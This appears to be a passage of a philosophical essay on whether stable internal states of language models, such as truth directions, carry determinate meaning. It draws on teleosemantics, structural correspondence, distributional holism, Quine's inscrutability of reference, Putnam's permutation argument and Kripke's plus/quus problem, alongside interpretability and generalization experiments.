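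Something can be both a statistical regularity and a representation. Smoke tends to occur with fire, and a fire lookout can use smoke as a sign of fire only because of that regularity. The remaining question is what else a regularity needs before it represents anything.

### Smoke and fire

One thing carries information about another if knowing the first reduces uncertainty about the second. Mutual information is the resulting fall in entropy, H, which here measures average uncertainty in bits:

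I(fire; smoke) = H(fire) − H(fire | smoke)

Suppose a valley has a fire on half of all days, so H(fire) is 1 bit. If smoke appears on 90% of the days with a fire and 10% of the days without one, a lookout who checks for smoke still has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about fire. Smoke therefore carries about 0.53 bits of information about fire.

Carrying information is too easy a standard for representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, notes that the measure of information is symmetrical, so fire carries exactly as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but also about the type of ink available at the factory that printed it.

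Correlation also cannot account for mistakes. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains what Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, and also when they see a horse in poor light. The state then correlates better with "dog, or horse in poor light" than with "dog". If correlation settled what the state was about, the state would be correct both times, and nobody could mistake a horse for a dog.

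Truth directions easily meet the information condition, since probes can use them to sort true statements from false ones on new topics. But activations carry information about many things, and some of these correlations are accidental. Landau and Keren report a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations grows as models get larger.

### Use and error

Yetman sets out three criteria for representation in language models that the philosopher Harding proposed in 2023. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

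The use criterion rules out the ink, because nobody navigates by it. Yetman's account makes the criterion more demanding. The state must help cause behaviour related to what it represents, and that behaviour must be robust, meaning it survives small changes in conditions. It also matters how the system uses the state. Someone who soaks up spilled milk with a map of Toronto is using the map, but not the information in it. Similarly, showing that an activation affects a model's output isn't enough, because the effect must also fit the proposed content. Millière and Buckner give an example that meets this requirement, in which researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations and the model got worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

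Marks and Tegmark's steering results are fairly good evidence that models use truth directions in short prompts. They don't show that these directions represent truth specifically, because a direction for probable text had some of the same effect. It is also unclear how robust the behaviour has to be. A long conversation about chakras is a bigger change than Yetman's condition seems meant to cover.

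Harding's third criterion, that a representation must be capable of error, is harder to apply. If a lookout sees smoke from a smoke machine and reports a fire, only the lookout is mistaken. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) also treat the possibility of error as essential. Their example is a group of neurons in the visual system that respond to edges but can also respond to an optical illusion when there is no edge.

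Yetman leaves this criterion out. One reason for including it was that correct representations should explain success and incorrect ones failure, but Yetman argues that they don't always do so. A driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. A map of Toronto that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else will serve a driver who stays on the highways. These cases show that accuracy doesn't guarantee success and isn't always needed for it. But calling the second map mostly wrong means comparing it with the city's actual streets, so the example assumes that maps can misrepresent.

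It is hard to say what would count as an error for a truth direction. For example, the early-layer direction in Llama-3.1-8B reverses with negation. If it represents truth, the model gets nearly every negated statement wrong at that stage, but if it represents close association between words, the model makes no mistake. The activations are the same under both descriptions, so something else must determine which is correct.

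### A function from training

Teleosemantics is a family of theories that base an internal state's content on its function, and determine that function from its history. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals with hearts survived, so pumping is the heart's function. A heart that thumps without pumping is failing to perform its function. On these theories, an internal state likewise represents whatever it was selected to carry information about. The selection need not be biological. Landau and Keren explain that, in the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version, a system can acquire such functions by learning from feedback.

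Coelho Mollo and Millière give two arguments that training does this for language models. The first concerns preference tuning, a later stage of training in which people compare a model's answers and developers make the preferred kind more probable. If people judge the answers only on factual accuracy, training strengthens internal states because they help the model get facts right, and tracking those facts becomes their function. A model that still makes things up can have states with this function, just as a weak heart still has the function of pumping.

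The second argument concerns the earlier and much longer stage in which the model learns to predict text. There are far more descriptions than situations, so tracking the situation can be more efficient than memorising descriptions. Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, developed directions in its activations for whether each square held the player's own piece, an opponent's piece or nothing. When researchers edited the activations to change an opponent's piece to the player's own, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect ordinary language models to develop such states only in limited areas, because most text doesn't follow strict rules as a game does.

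Both arguments leave some doubt about what the function is. Judges can only reward what they believe to be accurate, so a mistake they all share would be rewarded as much as the truth. Grindrod objected to the first argument for a different reason. Models are already impressive before preference tuning, and he found it odd that a relatively marginal procedure should determine whether they have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive output and content are separate matters, because some simple organisms have states with content and a complex system could produce impressive output without having any such states.

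Even if their account is right, it doesn't support the argument from stability. They imagine an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to be identical to a trained model's. It would compute the same activations for every prompt, and its directions would be just as stable. Yet they hold that its states would represent nothing, because no history makes some of its outputs successes and others failures. Even brief further training could begin to give the states content. On this view, premise 4 may be true of the trained model, since its states have semantic content, but the weights alone don't fix that content.

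### Maps that the system uses

Another family of theories compares representations to maps. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) examines whether these theories apply to models trained on text. A structural correspondence pairs internal states with external things so that relations among the states match relations among the things. In a rat's brain, for example, cells that respond to neighbouring places tend to be active together. In several language models, the activations for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves, with similar colours closer together.

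Correspondences are as easy to find as correlations. For example, distances in a frog's brain might happen to match those between asteroids in another galaxy. Williams therefore asks whether later processing responds to the internal relations, and whether the system succeeds at its tasks because those relations match the external ones.

On the first point, he cites an experiment by Merullo and colleagues on naming capital cities. They found that a model got from "Poland" to "Warsaw" by adding a particular vector. Adding the same vector to the activation for "China" tended to produce "Beijing", although it had no effect in 37% of cases. Some models therefore seem to respond to relations between vectors, at least sometimes.

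Whether a match explains success depends on the model's task. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would fail at naming capitals but succeed at predicting what people write. Williams thinks that learning to predict text gives a model the task of predicting what people write, whereas human feedback can give it the task of naming capitals. But a model that only predicts text might still use the real capitals as an intermediate step.

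To test this, he proposes adjusting a layer's geometry in two separate ways, one to match the real pairs of countries and capitals more closely and the other to match the statistics of text more closely. The two differ for countries such as Australia, which writers probably mention more often with Sydney than with Canberra. If the model relies on the real pairs, the first adjustment should improve its predictions more. Chen and colleagues did part of this for geography. When they pushed a city's activations away from its true coordinates, two models became worse at naming its country. But the researchers did not compare this with an adjustment based on text statistics.

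A truth direction is only a line with two ends, so it has little structure for such a theory to use. It could preserve only logical relations. Adding "not" to a statement should move it to the other end, and "A and B" should be at the true end only if A and B both are. The direction in Llama's early layers fails the test with "not", while a direction available from the middle layers passes it.

### Truth from co-occurrence

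Use, function and success all depend on what a truth direction does for a model, which may depend on why training produced it. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to later say that the Earth is flat, so a model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the second.

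They have only weak evidence that real text is like this. In 2,913 news articles, annotators had labelled 2.09% of event mentions as certainly false. Two mentions from the same article were both false in 0.09% of cases, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance. But the annotators were labelling whether an article presents an event as having happened, so "The strike did not take place" would count as mentioning a false event, even though the sentence may well be true.

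Their experiments with small models are more informative. The training data consisted of invented four-token sequences: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. One might be "capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". With probability ρ, both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. Once a model has memorised the correct attributes, knowing which kind of sequence it is reading makes the last token easier to predict. With very many possible attributes, the average saving in bits is:

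saving = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

This comes to 1 bit if half the sequences are true, and about .08 bits if 99% are.

A one-layer model can detect falsehood by retrieving the expected attribute and subtracting the one in its input. Suppose the first number in its activations is constant, the second is for Paris and the third is for Rome.

| Text | Activation | Activation divided by its length |
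|---|---|---|
| France, Paris | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Italy, Rome | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| France, Rome | (1, 1, −1) | (.58, .58, −.58) |
| Italy, Paris | (1, −1, 1) | (.58, −.58, .58) |

In the middle column, the two false cases lie on opposite sides of the true ones, so no linear probe can separate true from false. The model then normalises each activation by dividing it by its length. This makes the first number 1 for true statements and .58 for false ones, so a linear probe can separate them.

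Ravfogel and colleagues trained models on such sequences, with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and 99% of the sequences true. The models memorised the correct attributes within 1,000 batches. A truth direction appeared quite suddenly, but only after about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the models began to assign a lower probability to the correct second attribute when the first had been false. No truth direction appeared when every training sequence was true.

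Larger models behave in some of the ways the hypothesis predicts. In Llama-3-8B, the correct answer to a simple factual prompt was about 4.5 times as probable after true sentences as after false ones. Adding the model's truth direction to its activations tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences. In Pythia-6.9B, a probe gradually got better at distinguishing true from false preceding contexts as the model trained, reaching an AUROC of about .83. But Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that normalisation produced the truth direction in Pythia-6.9B. They present their mechanism as one way truth directions can arise, and probably not the only one.

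### Does the origin debunk the content?

If truth directions do arise like this, one could conclude that they have nothing to do with truth. In the artificial data, the "true" attribute is simply the most frequent one. If the data had usually paired France with Rome, the same training would have put "France, Rome" at the true end of the direction, regardless of the facts about France.

The direction may track whether a whole sequence is reliable rather than whether an individual statement is true. A random attribute is occasionally correct by luck, but knowing whether the sequence is reliable helps the model predict the next attribute. In real text, this might correspond to whether the writer is reliable. A direction that tracks the writer's reliability could well shift when a model starts playing someone who believes in chakras.

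On the other hand, a detector's history usually helps explain what it detects. Frogs snap at small dark things that fly past because such things have usually been flies. This is a reason to say that the frog is after flies, and that it has made a mistake when it catches something else. In real text, "Paris" often follows "the capital of France is" largely because Paris is the capital and most writers know it. The facts therefore help explain the word frequencies, which in turn help explain the direction. This connection runs through other people's words, but that is not an objection in itself. As Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it.

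Under the co-occurrence explanation, the direction also has much of what theories of representation require. It is useful for adjusting the model's confidence according to the preceding text, and training favoured it for that reason. It can also be wrong, for instance by putting a little-known truth at the false end.

So this origin is a reason to think that the direction represents something, but not that it represents truth rather than what texts usually state. The two match in nearly all the training data and differ mainly on popular mistakes and obscure facts. Marks and Tegmark's statements were too uncontroversial to distinguish them. In a model that has only learned to predict text, the direction more plausibly represents what texts usually state, because on Williams's account such a model succeeds when it repeats a popular mistake in the right place.

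Human feedback could change this. If developers reward accurate answers, an existing direction may acquire the function of tracking accuracy. Its content would then change, perhaps without any change in the direction itself.

### Meaning as a pattern of neighbours

According to teleosemantics and Williams's account, a model's content comes from its connections with things outside the text. Another tradition holds that relations among words help give words their meanings. If so, a model that has learned the statistics of how people use words may already have learned some of what those words mean.

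Distributional semantics, a branch of computational linguistics, starts from the hypothesis that words with similar meanings occur in similar surroundings. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, illustrate it with invented counts of how often three animal words occur near three others:

| | "paws" | "bark" | "wing" |
|---|---|---|---|
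| "dog" | 50 | 77 | 3 |
| "cat" | 48 | 4 | 2 |
| "bird" | 0 | 10 | 47 |

If each row is treated as a vector, the cosine is .61 for "dog" and "cat" but only .06 for "cat" and "bird". Grindrod and colleagues classify this approach as a form of holism, the view that a word has its meaning because of its relations to many or all other words in the language.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, defend conceptual role theory, a related theory of concepts. They give the example of a postage stamp, which could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only online, so no list of examples settles what the concept covers. The concept depends instead on how it is connected with payment, letters and delivery. They conclude that finding out what a model means requires examining how its internal states relate to one another, because its training data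 and architecture alone can't settle the matter. They count reference to objects as one optional aspect of a concept's role.

Coelho Mollo and Millière object that relations among representations never connect them to the world. Someone who knows no Chinese can't learn it from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. They accept that inferential relations may be enough for words such as "and", but not for words that stand for things. In a thought experiment by Bender and Koller, an octopus learns to imitate telegraph messages between two islands but has never come across a coconut. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut. They compare the octopus to people who knew a good deal about water before anyone discovered its chemical composition.

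Closeness in a vector space is also only a rough guide to a word's role. In a model that Grindrod and colleagues built from Wikipedia articles, "can" and "must" have a cosine similarity of .89. Yet "she must leave" implies that she isn't permitted to stay, and "she can leave" doesn't. The two words occur in similar contexts but permit different inferences, and conceptual role theorists care about the inferences.

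If relations are what matter, the pattern of neighbours has to stay the same, and rotating the whole space does not change that pattern. By this standard, some of the best evidence for a stable meaning is that representations in DeepSeek-V3 largely kept the same neighbours when researchers replaced sentences with paraphrases. The result is weaker support for premise 5, because more than one assignment of meanings may fit the same pattern.

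### The instability objection

Fodor and Ernie Lepore argued that holism makes meaning too unstable. If a word's meaning depends on its relations to all other words, learning one new word may change the meaning of every word. No two people have exactly the same vocabulary, so no two people would mean the same thing by any word, and it would be hard to explain how they communicate.

Holists usually answer that communication requires only similar meanings. Fodor and Lepore replied that any two things are similar in some respect, so a holist has to say which respects count. Distance in a vector space seems to specify this, but two words may be close in one space and far apart in another. Distances within one space also don't provide a way to compare it with a space of a different number of dimensions.

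Grindrod and colleagues respond by comparing lists of nearest neighbours, a method that works across any two spaces. They first counted which words occur near each other in Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans* (about 522,000 words). They then added a Hemingway story of just under 1,500 words and counted again.

| Word | Uses in Stein | Uses in Hemingway | Nearest neighbours before | Nearest neighbours after |
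|---|---|---|---|---|
| "know" | 1,405 | 3 | understand, it, see, think | understand, it, see, think |
| "glass" | 2 | 5 | chandeliers, prisms, brocade, couches | saucer, waiter, table, leaves |

All the listed cosines for "know" changed slightly, as the objection predicts, but its nine nearest neighbours stayed in the same order. The neighbours of "glass" changed completely because the story is set in a café, where people drink from glasses.

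Grindrod and colleagues found something similar when they trained one neural model on 143 million words from Wikipedia and another on the same text plus 21 million words from a philosophy encyclopedia. The neighbours of "can" hardly changed. But "atomism" occurs 9 times in the Wikipedia text and 662 times in the encyclopedia, and three of its ten listed neighbours were replaced, with "metaphysics" among the new ones. They regard this sensitivity as an advantage, because a word's meaning should change when people start using it differently. On how similar two people's meanings must be for them to communicate, they suggest that successful communication may be a matter of degree.

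This answers the claim that any change disrupts everything, at least for common words. But the experiments varied the training text, while the argument from stability is about changes to the prompt. They also don't distinguish a change of meaning from a change of opinion. During the chakras conversation, statements about chakras moved from one end of Gemma's factuality direction to the other. If every relation counts towards meaning, then the meaning of "chakra" changed. It seems more natural to say that the word kept its meaning while the model, or the character it was playing, endorsed different claims. To say this, a holist has to decide which relations matter to meaning, and can't do so from neighbour lists alone.

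### When is a regularity merely statistical?

A statistical regularity that nothing in the system uses is clearly not a representation. Williams borrows an example from Shea in which the neurons in someone's brain differ slightly in colour, and the colours happen to match a pattern in the person's surroundings. No process in the brain responds to the colours, so they represent nothing.

Critics of language models usually object that the models retrieve stored patterns without working anything out. Yetman compares this to a multiplication table that goes up to 12 × 12 and can't help with 13 × 12. Some models clearly do more. After researchers removed a quarter of the possible games from Othello-GPT's training data, 99.98% of its moves were still legal when they tested it on the full range of games.

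A defender of the retrieval view could say that models match new inputs to similar old ones. For example, a translation program that had never seen "kitty" might give the French word for "kitten" because the two words share letters. Yetman rightly answers that such a program would still represent features of its input, but those features would be pairs of letters, and the program would not represent cats. A regularity can therefore represent one content, such as letter pairs, while being merely statistical with respect to another, such as cats.

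A truth direction might represent what texts usually state rather than what is true. One could test this with sums of two twelve-digit numbers. Almost none of these sums appear in any text, so a direction that separates correct ones from incorrect ones can't be tracking how often people state them. One could also use popular mistakes that writers rarely correct, choosing cases where the model can derive the right answer from other information it has learned. If the same direction tracked the correct answers in both tests, and changing it altered what the model later relied on, "what texts usually state" would no longer describe what it represents. If it tracked the popular mistakes and couldn't separate the sums, its link with truth would be merely statistical, even if it stayed the same across prompts.

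## Determinacy: how many meanings fit the same stable state

Testing a model on sums that appear in no text could show whether a truth direction represents what is true or what people usually write, because the two interpretations predict different results. Philosophers have also described rival interpretations that agree in every case anyone has checked, and others that would agree in every possible case. If these rivals are genuine, a state could have content but no single correct interpretation, and premise 5 would fail.

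### Rabbits and rabbit parts

Quine imagined a linguist trying to translate an unknown language from scratch. A speaker points towards a rabbit and says "gavagai". *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) applies the case to AI and mentions three meanings that would fit: a rabbit, a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and an undetached rabbit part. These three are always in view together.

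If an SAE feature is active on every mention of a rabbit and on nothing else, it has perfect specificity and coverage whether we label it "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part".

Rane and colleagues also mention an image classifier that learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) treats this as an example of Quine's problem, usually called the inscrutability of reference. But testing the classifier on a photograph of a wolf on grass would show whether it responds to the wolf or the snow, and no photograph could show a whole rabbit without rabbit parts.

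One might try asking the model about a brown rabbit with a white foot. The foot is a white rabbit part, so if "rabbit" meant "undetached rabbit part", the model should agree that there is a white one. It should also count many of them. A model that reports one brown rabbit seems to have ruled out the parts interpretation. Quine's answer is to reinterpret the other words at the same time:

| Word | Usual interpretation | Rival interpretation |
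|---|---|---|
| "rabbit" | is a rabbit | is an undetached rabbit part |
| "white" | is white | belongs to a white animal |
| "same" | is the same thing as | belongs to the same animal as |

Under the rival interpretation, the foot no longer counts as "white", because it belongs to a brown animal. All the parts count as the "same" one, so the model's count of one is correct.

According to Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, Quine's favourite argument for inscrutability generalises this move. It uses a proxy function, a rule that replaces each object with another, such as the region of space it fills. "Rabbit" would then apply to regions filled by rabbits, and "asleep" to regions filled by sleeping things. "The rabbit is asleep" would be true in exactly the same situations as before.

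### Swapping Paris and Rome

Putnam's permutation argument does the same thing by shuffling the objects that words refer to. As *Structure and Categoricity* (2015) explains, he starts with an interpretation that makes all the right sentences true, and constructs another that makes the same sentences true but gives some words different referents. Suppose π is a rule that swaps Paris and Rome and leaves everything else alone. Each relation R gets a replacement, R*:

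R* holds between π(x) and π(y) exactly when R holds between x and y

| Word | Usual interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | Paris | Rome |
| "Rome" | Rome | Paris |
| "France" | France | France |
| "is the capital of" | Pairs Paris with France and Rome with Italy | Pairs Rome with France and Paris with Italy |

"Paris is the capital of France" is true on both interpretations. On the second, "Paris" refers to Rome, and "is the capital of" refers to a new relation that pairs Rome with France. If a language model has an internal state for each of these words, we can reinterpret those states in the same way. Doing so changes nothing in the network, so every activation, cosine similarity and inference stays the same.

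This challenges the view that relations between a model's states determine what the states refer to. A holist can reply that meaning consists only of those relations, such as which words are neighbours. On this account, permuting the referents doesn't change a word's meaning, but the meaning of "Paris" doesn't determine which city it refers to.

A rich enough pattern of relations might still fit only one set of objects. Lässig (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, using small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each network had ten output neurons, one per digit. Lässig hid which neuron stood for which digit and tried to work it out from the cosine similarities between the neurons' weights.

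The method compared each test network's pattern of relations with the average pattern of five networks whose labels were known. For ten test networks, it tried all 3,628,800 orderings of the neurons and picked the one that fitted best. It correctly identified 38% of the neurons in networks with ordinary training, compared with 10% by guessing. It identified all the neurons in networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some neurons during training. Both kinds of network recognised digits about equally well, so a network can do its task well even if its pattern of relations is ambiguous.

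With two neurons, the method did no better than chance. The similarity between two neurons is the same from either side, so it can't be used to tell them apart. With more neurons, the similarity patterns were less symmetrical and the method did better.

Lässig argues that the decoding method discovers structure in a network instead of imposing an interpretation on it. But people had labelled the five reference networks. If they had swapped "3" and "8" throughout, the method would have recovered the swapped labels just as reliably. The measure of ambiguity also assumes a known context, including that the neurons stand for digits. Lässig suggests that a decoder might also recover the context, since another decoder could tell with 99.8% accuracy which of two image collections a dropout network had learned from. But that decoder also learned from labelled examples. The experiments therefore show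 that similar training can produce a recognisable pattern, but they don't show what connects the pattern with digits.

### Plus and quus

Kripke's problem, which he drew from Wittgenstein, is about how to continue a rule. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, present it with someone who has never added a number as large as 57. She now has to work out 68 plus 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another function, "quus":

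x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

Plus and quus give the same answer for every sum a speaker has ever done. The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 add up to 125, but asks what fact about her makes "plus" mean addition rather than quus, so that she should answer 125 and not 5.

A model's frozen weights seem to provide such a fact. They fix its output for 68 plus 57 even if that sum never appeared in training. If the model answers 125, it isn't computing quus. Philosophers call this kind of account dispositional, because it explains meaning by what someone would do in new cases. Barman and colleagues object that one can still ask how anyone knows a disposition is for plus and not quus. The objection is weaker for a model, since researchers can run the same weights on any sum that fits in the prompt.

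Mistakes are a more serious difficulty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists systematic errors among the problems for the dispositional view, along with the fact that dispositions are finite. Suppose a model adds correctly up to 20 digits but never carries into the 21st. We could say that it means addition and makes mistakes in long sums, or that it computes a different function, which leaves out that carry, and makes no mistakes. Both descriptions predict every output correctly, but they differ on which outputs are errors, and the weights don't determine which description is right.

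A defender could look at how the model calculates. If it worked column by column and one component sometimes lost the carry, the defender could reasonably call that component faulty. But it is faulty only if the model is supposed to add, which may depend on what its developers wanted or what training rewarded. There may also be no clean procedure to find. Barman and colleagues cite research by Nikankin and others showing that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of a general algorithm.

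The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* names non-reductionism as the other widely discussed direct answer to Kripke. On this view, meaning addition by "plus" is a fact that doesn't reduce to facts of any other kind. A non-reductionist could say that a model means addition, but couldn't derive this from the model's weights.

### A test based on Kripke's challenge

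Barman and colleagues turned the problem into a set of tests of whether models can form a rule and keep applying it. One test used 214 pairs of school mathematics problems. In the first problem of one pair, Janet produces 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to express her income as a formula:

f(a, b, c, d) = (a − b − c) × d

The model then had to apply its own formula to a second problem, in which a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps 89 for testing and 53 for calibration, and sells the rest for $17 each. The correct answer is 205 × $17 = $3,485. For comparison, the model also solved this problem directly.

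The test covered ten models. The results for two of them show that models with similar scores on the direct problems can differ in applying the formula. The last column gives results for a version with a wider range of numbers.

| Model | Solved directly | Applied its own formula | Applied it to a wider range of numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 91.6% | 86.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |

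Qwen3-32B found the right formula for 191 of the first problems. It applied the formula correctly in 181 cases with the original numbers, but in only 90 with the wider range.

Another test gave models an explicit rule for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked them to write down every step. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% for five-digit numbers to 39% for 35-digit ones, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 82% to 0%. Even at five digits, only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct sums had correct steps. A model given a rule therefore may not use it to produce its answers.

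Barman and colleagues also trained smaller models on addition and then tested them on longer numbers. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on numbers of up to 20 digits.

| Training method | Up to 20 digits | 21–22 digits | 23–24 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Text with markers that line up the columns | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

The markers contain no instructions for carrying, so losing track of the columns probably explains part of the failure with ordinary text.

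When Llama-3.2-1B had only ordinary training, a probe could read the last digit of a sum from its activations just 12.7% of the time. Extra training on the structure of numbers raised this to 84.8%, but the model still got only 0.1% of sums right when the numbers were three or four digits longer than any in its training. The probe used numbers below 1,000, so the readable state may not survive in long sums. Even so, finding it in short sums would have been a poor guide to how the model handled longer ones.

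Barman and colleagues acknowledge that success on any finite set of new problems would leave Kripke's question open. Failure would also leave it open, because someone who makes mistakes with 35-digit numbers can still mean addition by "plus". They expect a system that follows a rule to get gradually worse as problems get harder, and they treat a sudden collapse as evidence that it has learned something else. But the markers show that a collapse can have a more ordinary cause. The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence about the best current systems. The tests are most useful for eliminating particular rivals. They also show that quus is less artificial than it looks, since a trained network can match addition over its training range and differ from it just beyond that range.

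### What could pick out one meaning

The swapped interpretation of "Paris" seems to ignore how the word is connected with the city. People visited Paris and wrote about it, and a model learned from what they wrote. Rome had no such role in most of those texts. *Structure and Categoricity* reports Putnam's reply that a theory about causes is "just more theory", and that one can permute its words like any others. A common answer is that the causal connection itself has to hold, whatever anyone's theory of it says. This seems right, but it places part of what fixes the meaning outside the weights.

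Causes still leave several candidates for what a state represents. Landau and Keren point out that the path from a dog to a response in someone's brain includes reflected light and an image on the retina, and it is unclear why the response should represent the dog and not one of these. For a language model, the path from a rabbit to an internal state also includes what writers believed and the words they chose. Facts about how the model uses the state help, for example if the state contributes to sensible advice on feeding rabbits. But Chalmers notes that theories based on use often leave many indeterminacies, which is one reason philosophers increasingly combine use with information.

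The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* argues that anyone who explains meaning in terms of other facts also needs a principle specifying which meanings those facts determine. Without one, the same facts could be compatible with any meaning. So even with a complete list of a model's activations, causes and effects, we would still need such a principle to establish which meanings they determine.

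David Lewis proposed that when several interpretations fit the way people use a word, the correct one assigns it the most natural property. He thought that some properties mark real similarities between things, while others are artificial combinations. Addition is more natural than quus, which needs an arbitrary threshold. Similarly, being the capital of a country is more natural than a relation that pairs Rome with France and Paris with Italy.

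This reply is the most useful one for a defender of fixed meaning. Which properties are natural doesn't depend on who uses a model or where, so identical weights could have the same content everywhere, at least for states about arithmetic. Naturalness helps less with "water", since H₂O and XYZ seem equally natural. It also does little to settle whether a direction represents truth or what people usually write, because neither is obviously artificial. And a model might group things in a way that people find unnatural. The principle would then give its states neater meanings than they have.

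### Borrowing meaning from other speakers

A language community might supply what a model lacks. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give a case that Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, adapt as follows. Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In fact, Gödel proved it. Yet when Lucy repeats the claim, she is talking about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model could refer to Peano for the same reason, since its training text consists of words with a history of meaningful use.

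Kripke thought that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Putnam also required certain intentions, such as intending to refer to the same kind of stuff as other speakers. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be undemanding, because many speakers couldn't describe it. They see no clear argument that models can't have it.

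Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that theories of language are a better guide than theories of the mind to whether a model's output is meaningful. Words belong to an existing linguistic system, so the output could be meaningful even if the model has no mental states. On an account he takes from the philosopher Gareth Evans, models can use names meaningfully but can't be among the speakers who sustain a naming practice.

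A community can also provide a standard for mistakes, which is close to Kripke's answer to the sceptic. Other English speakers will correct someone who says that 68 plus 57 is 5. Barman and colleagues point out that a model taking a test is measured only against a fixed record of past judgements, whereas a speaker is accountable to a continuing practice. Users and developers do correct models in use to some extent, though when developers retrain a model they change its weights.

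But deference explains the meaning of words, and the argument from stability is about internal states. English speakers have a practice for using the word "coffee" but none for a feature in layer 18 of Llama. If a researcher labels that feature "coffee", the label has the word's public meaning, but the labeling doesn't give the feature that meaning.

### The same problem in people

These puzzles were originally about people. One can permute the referents of a person's thoughts as easily as those of a model's states, and Kripke's sceptic asked about a human being. If the arguments show that models have no determinate meanings, they seem to show the same about people. Most philosophers would rather conclude that the arguments are flawed.

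This is a good reply to a critic who uses the puzzles against models alone, but it doesn't support the argument from stability, because repeated patterns of activity in someone's brain wouldn't rule out quus either. If people do have determinate meanings, those meanings may depend on perception, action, other speakers or consciousness. Lässig, for instance, starts from the idea that a brain state in which someone sees a red square couldn't equally be one in which she sees a green triangle. If experience fixes content in this way, a model without experience would lack a source of determinate meaning that people have, however stable its states.

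### Whether output needs intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think models lack intentions. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Her listeners will take her to mean the equipment, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false. If so, her intention helps determine what "bat" meant.

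They extend the point to all words. A string of marks has no meaning by itself and could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so a speaker has to pick out one set of conventions, though she needn't do this consciously. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and her intention consists in the fact that a belief containing the first concept led her to speak.

According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, models have nothing like this. Tokens are often not units of meaning, and the vector for "bat" is the same for both senses. A model learns from training only which tokens tend to follow others, and a similar network could process protein sequences instead of text. They conclude that a model's output is meaningless, but that readers give it "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. A reader might do the same with an ant's trail that happened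 to look like a sentence.

Their point about "bat" is true of the token embedding but not of the contextual vector, which can differ when the earlier text differs. Suppose a prompt describes a cave at dusk, and the model then writes "A bat is stuck in the window." Researchers find an internal state that recurs when "bat" means the animal. When they replace it with the one for sports equipment, the next sentence mentions a cracked handle instead of wings. The model would then have two separate states, one of which helped produce the output, much as one of Sita's concepts led her to speak. Stability matters because a state that did this in only one prompt would be a poor candidate for a concept.

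If the prompt gave no clue, the model might write the same sentence without being in either state, and its output would then be ambiguous. Hattiangadi and Schoubye note that it would be odd for Sita to make the statement if she didn't know which kind of bat she meant.

Stable states help less with their more general objection, that vectors are open to as many interpretations as marks on paper. They illustrate it with an AND-gate, a circuit that outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. It has the same structure as the logical rules for "and", but its inputs might be statements or just high and low voltages. So a model's "and" doesn't get its usual meaning from following those rules unless the parts it joins already have content.

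They also imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model would plausibly learn the same weights from them. The permuted interpretation of "Paris" suggests how the texts could match, because it leaves the truth of every sentence unchanged. But if the two communities used the same sentences in the same situations, it would be hard to explain why one spoke English* and the other English. The explanation would have to rely on facts outside the texts, such as which city people were dealing with when they named it.

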